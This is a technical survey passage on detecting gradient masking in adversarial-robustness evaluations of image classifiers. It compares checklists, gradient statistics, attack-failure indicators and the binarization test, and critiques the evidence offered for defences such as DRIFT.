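An iterative attack has more chances to correct its course than a one-step attack, and a white-box attacker can always ignore the gradients. With no limit on the size of the perturbation, an attacker can replace an image of a cat with one of a truck, so accuracy should fall to zero.

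### Passing the checklist

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide that includes most of these checks in a longer list, calls its items "neither necessary nor sufficient". One reason is that every comparison depends on two attacks, and both may be weak. For example, gradient-free attacks often fail on randomised defences, so a weak white-box attack can still beat them.

Popovic and colleagues found that parametric noise injection fits this description. Its designers had reported that it passed all five checks. Popovic and colleagues added it to an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and tested it on 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255. In one version, accuracy under 10-step PGD rose from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged gradients over 25 runs, accuracy was 44.5%, so the noise had made the network less robust.

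Researchers still use the checklist. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports that its defence passes every check. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, argues against masking partly because white-box attacks worked much better than attacks transferred from other models. Popovic and colleagues' example shows that such results can't rule out masking.

### Gradient statistics on 25 networks

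The checklist also doesn't measure how severe the masking is. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes looked for a measure of severity that would require less computation than a strong attack. The paper is the most direct test of gradient statistics as masking detectors.

Gomes used 25 CIFAR-10 networks, all ResNet-18s or Wide ResNets. Three were undefended, 11 had simple defences such as adversarial training or a Jacobian penalty, and 11 came from published papers. Gomes checked each for gradient masking with the checklist, AutoAttack and an extra rule that a large gap between accuracy under a one-step attack and under stronger attacks is suspicious. By these tests, six networks masked their gradients. The table compares them with two undefended ones.

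| Network | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | FGSM–PGD cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on FGSM at 16/255 | 77.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.07 |
| Trained on FGSM at 8/255, after catastrophic overfitting | 73.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.07 |
| Trained on Step-ll at 16/255 | 57.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.22 |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 0% | 0.12 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 39.0% | 0.45 |
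| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 39.0% | 0.48 |
| Undefended ResNet-18, 100 epochs | 43.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.06 |
| Undefended ResNet-18, 20 epochs | 3.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.29 |

(Step-ll is a one-step attack towards the class that the network considers least likely. Gradient clipping limits the gradients used to update the weights during training. An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

The network in the top row is the clearest case. Its accuracy rose from 71% on clean images to 77% under FGSM at 8/255 and 88.5% at 16/255, but PGD reduced it to zero.

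Masking is harder to detect in Feature Scatter. PGD was more effective than FGSM, unlimited PGD reduced accuracy to zero, and SPSA, a black-box attack, did only half a point better than PGD. AutoAttack was the only test that revealed a large problem.

Gomes then computed five statistics for each network:

- **Gradient length** is the average Euclidean length of the loss gradient at the image.
- **FGSM–PGD cosine** is the cosine between the perturbations that FGSM and a 10-step PGD attack produce. It shows whether the first gradient points towards the place where the longer attack ends up.
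- **Linearisation error** is the error in predicting the chosen class's logit at a perturbed image from its gradient at the original, divided by the size of the actual logit.
- **PGD collinearity** is the average cosine between successive PGD perturbations. The values are so low that these must be the separate steps, not the running totals.
- **Robustness information** compares the gradient of a logit difference at the image with the same gradient at the boundary point that DeepFool finds.

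The ranges below are for test images, with a limit of 8/255 for the FGSM–PGD cosine and the linearisation error.

| Statistic | Six masked networks | Sixteen other defended networks | Three undefended networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.021–0.742 | 0.008–0.052 | 0.068–0.254 |
| FGSM–PGD cosine | 0.07–0.48 | 0.58–0.79 | 0.06–0.29 |
| Linearisation error | 2.0–11.3 | 0.09–1.1 | 3.9–5.4 |
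| PGD collinearity | 0.06–0.31 | 0.43–0.68 | 0.04–0.17 |
| Robustness information | 0.14–0.79 | 0.51–0.91 | 0.34–0.78 |

The FGSM–PGD cosine, the linearisation error and PGD collinearity each separate the masked networks perfectly from the other defended ones. Gradient length and robustness information don't. Gomes recommends the FGSM–PGD cosine and PGD collinearity, which also separate the two groups on training images.

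This is a good result, particularly for Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, where ordinary PGD gave little sign of masking. But it follows partly from how the test was set up. Gomes labelled networks as masked mainly because FGSM did much worse than stronger attacks, and the FGSM–PGD cosine measures whether FGSM and PGD go in different directions, so the labels and the cosine are bound to be related.

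The undefended networks are a bigger problem, because all three score as badly as the masked ones. Ordinary training may mask gradients too, as Wu and colleagues suggested. The ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs fits this explanation, since its gap of 43 points between FGSM and AutoAttack is larger than Feature Scatter's 32.5. The ResNet-18 trained for 20 epochs doesn't fit, because its gradients did lead to adversarial examples. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 3%, yet its cosine of 0.29 is lower than Feature Scatter's. A low cosine shows that the loss bends between the image and the end of the attack, but the attack still crosses the boundary if it is very close.

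Agreement between attack steps doesn't measure robustness on its own, as Durgule also concluded. Gomes accepts that these statistics depend on the architecture, and recommends comparing each network with a robust one of the same design.

### Does a longer gradient signal masking?

Gomes expected that a defence that stops one-step attacks by masking would have longer gradients. The network trained on FGSM at 16/255 fits this description and has the longest gradients of all 25 networks.

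The argument depends on knowing that the defence stops one-step attacks, which gradient length alone doesn't show. All three undefended networks had longer gradients than any of the 16 unmasked defended ones, and Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation had shorter gradients than five of those 16.

The relationship is even weaker on training images. The gradient-clipping network had an average gradient length of 0.0001, compared with 0.0045 to 0.0099 for the nine published defences that Gomes considered unmasked. The network classified every training image correctly, probably with such high confidence that the cross-entropy gradient almost vanished. AutoAttack still reduced its accuracy on those images to zero.

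Linearisation error also fails to detect masking on training images. Two masked defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, had the lowest errors of all 25 networks on these images (0.014 and 0.019), so they would have ranked as the smoothest.

### Looking for faults in the attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, check the attack instead of scoring the network. They define six indicators, each of which detects a particular fault:

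| Indicator | When it triggers |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by at least 10% at random points very close to the image |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that isn't one |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps |
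| Transfer failure | The attack fools a substitute network but not the real one |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a perturbation limit |

Silent success sounds like an unlikely mistake, but Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of four widely used software libraries.

The unstable-predictions indicator is the only one that measures roughness. It uses 100 random points $x_i$ within a Euclidean distance of 0.001:

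$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \left|\frac{L(x) - L(x_i)}{L(x)}\right|,\; 1\right).$$

These points are about a thousand times closer to the image than copies of a CIFAR-10 image with $\sigma = 0.02$ noise, so the indicator can miss coarser ripples.

| Classifier | Average $V$ | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy after fixing the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.022 | 0% | No fix needed |
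| Adversarially trained | 0.0006 | 48% | No fix needed |
| k-WTA | 0.407 | 67% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 1.000 | 32% | 0% |
| Defensive distillation | 0.00000 | 95% | 1% |

The distilled network is the smoothest of the five by this measure, but it is also one of the worst failures. Its softmax is saturated, so the loss hardly changes and the gradient is zero. The unavailable-gradients indicator detected the problem immediately. A roughness measure rates vanishing gradients as perfectly smooth, so it needs a separate check for them.

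Pintor and colleagues found that at least one indicator triggered for each of seven flawed evaluations, and none triggered for the two sound ones. They then tested six other published robust models, and the unconstrained-attack indicator triggered for all of them. They concluded that the robustness claims for these six models might be unreliable.

That conclusion may be too strong. Three of the six also appear in Gomes's study, where unlimited PGD reduced their accuracy to zero and their cosines looked normal. Pintor and colleagues used Auto-PGD, so the failure may come from how that attack behaves without a limit. An indicator identifies a fault in one attack on one image, which doesn't prove that the network masks its gradients. As Pintor and colleagues point out, a stronger attack might still succeed even when the indicators find no fault.

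### Planting adversarial examples

A more direct way to test an attack is to give it a network that certainly has adversarial examples. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build one for each image:

1. Choose random points well inside the attack limit, and a few exactly at the limit.
2. Run them all through the defended network, up to its last layer.
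3. Replace the last layer with a new two-class layer, and train it to separate the inner points from those at the limit.
4. Check that it separates them perfectly. If it doesn't, skip the image.
5. Run the original attack on the new network.

The points at the limit are now adversarial examples, so an attack that finds none has missed them. Zimmermann and colleagues call this the binarization test, and an attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of images. Most of the defended network is unchanged, so masking in its earlier layers remains. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new logits to match the range of the old ones, since very large logits could hide adversarial examples by themselves.

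The test must be hard enough that random guessing fails. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore run a random search with about as many tries as the attack, and make the test harder by moving the new boundary closer to the planted points. For one defence, this lowered the scores of two weak attacks, which had left robust accuracies of 32.3% and 8.2%. A third attack, which left a robust accuracy of only 0.7%, still passed every time.

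Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences with flawed evaluations, and 11 of the original attacks failed it. One attack found the planted examples for only 4% of images. Its code let part of the network keep changing during the attack. After they fixed this and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test on every image, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

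The two misses had different causes. In one evaluation, the attack moved images away from the network's predicted label instead of from the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test can't detect this because its two-class network makes no mistakes on clean images. The other miss was Feature Scatter, where the test was too easy and random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. Gomes's cosines did flag Feature Scatter, so the two approaches can complement each other.

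Zhang and colleagues applied the same test to Ensemble Everything Everywhere. The original evaluation, which relied on AutoAttack, passed it on only 60% of images, a clear sign that the defence's 61.8% robust accuracy was too high.

If an attack fails the binarization test, that is strong evidence that it is too weak to support a claim of robustness, although the defence might still be robust. An attack that passes can find the adversarial examples constructed for the test, but natural ones may be harder to find.

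*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses canaries (test cases introduced during training) to look for the inputs on which a defence is weakest. Such inputs can exist without any masking, because average robust accuracy can be high even when the defence does poorly on the worst cases.

### Error rates

| Test | Flawed cases detected | Alarms in other cases |
|---|---|---|
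| FGSM–PGD cosine (Gomes) | 6 of 6 masked networks | 0 of 16 defended networks, 3 of 3 undefended ones |
| Indicators of attack failure (Pintor and colleagues) | 7 of 7 flawed evaluations | 0 of 2 sound evaluations, 6 of 6 further robust models |
| Binarization test (Zimmermann and colleagues) | 11 of 13 flawed evaluations | 4 of 13 improved attacks |

The first row uses a cut-off between 0.48 and 0.58, chosen after seeing the results. Pintor and colleagues also set their thresholds using the classifiers they tested, so the tests would probably do worse on new defences than the first two rows suggest. The four alarms in the last row aren't necessarily mistakes, because Zimmermann and colleagues think there may be stronger attacks than the ones that broke those defences.

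Talluri (2026) presents *Auto-ART*, an automated testing tool that uses the first-order stationarity condition (FOSC) to check for masking. FOSC uses the gradient to estimate how much further an attack could raise the loss within the perturbation limit. Talluri reports that the tool was right in 92% of the configurations it flagged for masking.

That is a measure of false alarms, not of misses. A detector that flagged 25 of 100 masked networks and two unmasked ones would be right 93% of the time, but would miss 75. FOSC also has the same blind spot as the roughness measures. For an ℓ∞ attack it is

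$$\varepsilon \lVert \nabla_x L(x^t) \rVert_1 - (x^t - x^0)\cdot \nabla_x L(x^t),$$

which is zero at the strongest possible attack and also zero whenever the gradient vanishes.

The labels used to judge detectors may also be wrong. Talluri cites a newer attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences, so some networks that look sound under AutoAttack may be masked. Talluri also cites 2025 work that found masking in TRADES at certain training settings.

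### A nearly flat loss surface

*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) describes a defence that is particularly hard to judge. It puts four small trainable filters in front of an ImageNet classifier and picks one at random for each run. Training pushes the gradients through different filters to point in different directions, so that an attack on one filter doesn't work on the others. Guesmi and Shafique argue that this isn't masking because the whole system remains differentiable.

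The evidence is a plot of the loss of a ViT-B/16 around an image, averaged over 128 runs. It extends up to 3/255 each way along two random directions. The surface is almost a flat plane, and the loss varies by only about $4 \times 10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

But almost any differentiable loss would look flat at this scale. The move has a Euclidean length of at most 3/255, spread over 150,528 pixel values, so a typical value changes by less than a hundredth of a brightness step. An ℓ∞ attack at 4/255 can move the image about 500 times as far. Even the rippled loss $x + 0.1\sin(50x)$ stays within 5% of a straight line over a distance of 3/255 from zero.

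The shape of the plot also doesn't show whether the gradient is well-behaved or has nearly vanished. If the gradient were a thousand times smaller, the surface would still be a plane, and only the numbers on the colour scale would change. Those numbers suggest that the gradient isn't exactly zero at this image. Zhang and colleagues made their plot of Ensemble Everything Everywhere more useful by pointing one axis towards an adversarial example.

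Guesmi and Shafique also measured the gradient's length. The median was 1.67, and 90% of values were between 0.44 and 5.72. These lengths are better evidence against vanishing gradients, although a long gradient can still point the wrong way.

Another check compared the slope that the gradient predicts along a random direction $v$ with the slope they measured from two nearby points:

$$\left| v \cdot \nabla_x L(x) - \frac{L(x+\eta v) - L(x - \eta v)}{2\eta} \right|.$$

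They considered the median difference small, at between 0.005 and 0.008 depending on the step $\eta$. But with 150,528 pixel values and a gradient of length 1.67, the slope along a random direction is typically about $1.67/\sqrt{150528} \approx 0.004$. The error is therefore as large as the slope, and a gradient of zero would have given a similar error. Measuring the slope along the gradient, where it should be 1.67, would be a much better test.

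The attacks are more informative. At 4/255, PGD left the ViT-B/16 with 57.6% accuracy when it averaged the gradient over five runs per step, 44.4% with ten and 38.6% with 20. The headline result of 56.7% used five runs, so it is at least 18 points too high, and accuracy was still falling at 20 runs. Some of the apparent robustness came from poor estimates of the average gradient.

Five random draws leave out at least one of the four filters 77% of the time. If the choice of filter is the only source of randomness, an attacker may be able to avoid this problem easily by computing one gradient through each filter and averaging the four. This gives the exact gradient of the average loss and takes less computation than five random runs.
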